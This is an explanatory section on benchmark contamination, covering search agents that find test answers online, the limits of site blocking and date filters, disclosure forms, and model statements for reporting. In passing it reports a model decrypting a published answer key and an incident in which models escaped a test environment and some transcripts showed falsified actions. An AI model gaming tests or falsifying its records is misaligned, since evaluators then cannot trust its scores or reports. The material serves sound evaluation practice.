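A model with tools can find an answer that was never in its training data. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from the dataset site Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions dropped by about 15%. This lowers the score on the whole test by at most half a point, which can still matter when leading models have close scores.

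Search agents are more likely to come across the answers to older tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Tongyi agent on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent came across the answers to almost a quarter of the questions. It got about 95% of those right, compared with about 85% of the rest. If the two groups were equally hard, finding answers added about 2.5 points to the score.

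The researchers' headline figure, inflation of up to 4%, is less well supported. It appears to come from 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on the full set and 20.8% on the questions where its searches found no suspicious sites. But it found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which could add at most 2 points to its score. The rest of the gap may be due to a difference in difficulty between the questions.

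Finding answers online also adds little to a model's score if it can already answer the questions without searching. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical test. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

The most reliable control is to remove web access. The chart question doesn't need it, because the image contains everything required. The builder must also check the test environment for answer files, old results and version histories that contain the solution. For tests of search ability, evaluators can provide a fixed collection of documents. BrowseComp-Plus, for example, has about 100,000 documents that people have checked.

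Blocking selected websites is weaker because copies turn up elsewhere, and date filters are weaker still. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues asked models to forecast past events using only pages from before each event. Google's date filter still let through a page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55%. Encrypting the answers may not help. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records a case in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the published answer key.

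Evaluators should therefore also read the transcripts, including search queries and visited pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that such a review flagged 11 unintended solutions on BrowseComp. Anthropic blocked more sites and reran the questions, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Outsiders cannot see the full search history of many commercial research agents, so only the provider can review those transcripts properly.

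Transcripts are poor evidence if a model escapes the test environment, because it may be able to alter them. Angulo and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which models escaped and some transcripts contained falsified actions. They recommend monitoring the environment from outside, which can detect an escape but not prevent it.

### How to write a contamination statement

A builder cannot guarantee, when releasing a benchmark, that the last route is controlled, because that depends on how an evaluator runs the test. Angulo and colleagues therefore attach their disclosure form to each reported score. The form has four fields: scores for subgroups of items, the test setup and number of attempts, contamination controls, and whether others can regenerate the items. Under contamination controls, the evaluator marks each of the five routes as "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or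 "not applicable".

An evaluator who reports "unknown" should give one of three reasons. "Unverifiable" means the evaluator has no way to find out, as with a closed model's training data. "Not assessed" means the evaluator could have checked but did not. "Withheld" means the evaluator knows but will not disclose it. Without a reason, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator was unable to check or did not try. Often only the developer can establish whether a model was exposed to an item or its source, which is why *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) calls on developers to publish train-test overlap figures.

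An entry of "controlled" also needs careful reading. In a sample record for a genomics benchmark, Angulo and colleagues mark exposure to the item as "controlled" because the labelled test items are unpublished and carry a canary. These precautions do not prove that no copy leaked. The same record marks answers found during the test as "controlled", although nobody monitored the environment from outside. This entry should be "unknown" under the form's rules, and the form's checking program flags it.

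Some builders may want to report a number instead of "unknown". *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) describes a way to select items so that the expected share of contaminated ones stays below a limit, such as 10%. The method compares each item's membership score with the scores of texts known to have been in every tested model's training data. It keeps items that show much weaker signs of membership than those texts across all the models. In one experiment with a 10% limit, it kept 44.7% of the clean items, while a simpler version kept 9.4%.

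The guarantee holds only if the texts known to be in the training data resemble the contaminated items. Texts that a builder can be sure were included are often widely copied, so the method could wrongly keep an item that appeared only once in a model's training data. The method also needs membership scores from every model, which rules out most closed-weight models.

### What published documents disclose

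Angulo and colleagues tested their categories on 41 documents: 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and nine reports by outside evaluators. Two people who had not helped design the scheme looked at the first capability score in each document. For each of the five routes and the three other fields, they recorded whether the document gave full details, a partial mention or nothing, or whether the category did not apply.

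They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when one code dominates. If two coders each choose "nothing" for a random 90% of documents, they will still agree on about 82% of them.

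| Route | Full details | Any mention | Same code from both coders | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item itself | 5% | 21% | 69% | 0.33 |
| Source material | 0% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Later-known outcome | 8% | 16% | 83% | 0.31 |
| General pattern | 8% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Answers found during the test | 5% | 38% | 55% | 0.24 |

The disclosure figures cover 38 documents, except those for answers found during the test, which cover 21. No document addressed all five routes. The agreement figures cover 29 documents because they exclude those the coders had used for practice or disagreed about including. Across all eight categories, κ ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one coder coded five documents a second time, κ was 0.84.

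The two zeros mostly reflect how rarely documents mention source material or general patterns, but the low agreement on answers found during the test is a real problem with the scheme. Ten of the 18 disagreements that remained after a clarification were about whether the category applied. The disclosure rates are also uncertain because one of the paper's authors settled the disputed codes. The rate of full disclosure for answers found during the test could have been anywhere from 0% to 45%, depending on those decisions. Angulo and colleagues have since added stricter rules but have not tested them.

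The audit is too small to measure disclosure across the field, but it gives a good reason not to rely on labels. If trained coders disagree about what "controlled" covers, other readers will too. A statement should therefore give the facts behind each label.

### A weak statement and a sound one

Suppose the chart benchmark has been public for some time, and the builder has since put the questions into a house style, redrawn the charts from the same data and added items from four more sources. The benchmark could still be in the training data, with all its answers unchanged. It would therefore be weak to state, "This benchmark is contamination-free. We rewrote every question, redrew every chart, used five sources and added a canary string," because those steps could all have been taken without making the first sentence true.

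A sound statement for a test of the same benchmark on a closed-weight model might have these entries:

| Route | Entry |
|---|---|
| The item itself | Unknown (unverifiable). An earlier version with the same answers has been public since March 2025, and the developer does not release its training data. |
| Source material | Not controlled. All charts come from published reports, and some reports state the answer in the text. |
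| Later-known outcome | Not applicable. No question asks for a prediction. |
| General pattern | Unknown (not assessed). Nobody compared scores on original and altered charts. |
| Answers found during the test | Controlled. The model had the chart and a code tool, but no network access or answer files. Two people read every transcript, and logs kept outside the test environment show no outgoing connections. |

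The evaluator would add the model version, the settings, the number of attempts, and the score and margin of error for each source. The statement should also mention that there is no generator for new items.

The builder could change the first two entries to "controlled" for the tested model version by giving every chart new values and a new answer after that version's release, and by keeping the new items offline until the test. The first entry would go back to "unknown" for the developer's next model, because running the test would have sent the developer the questions.
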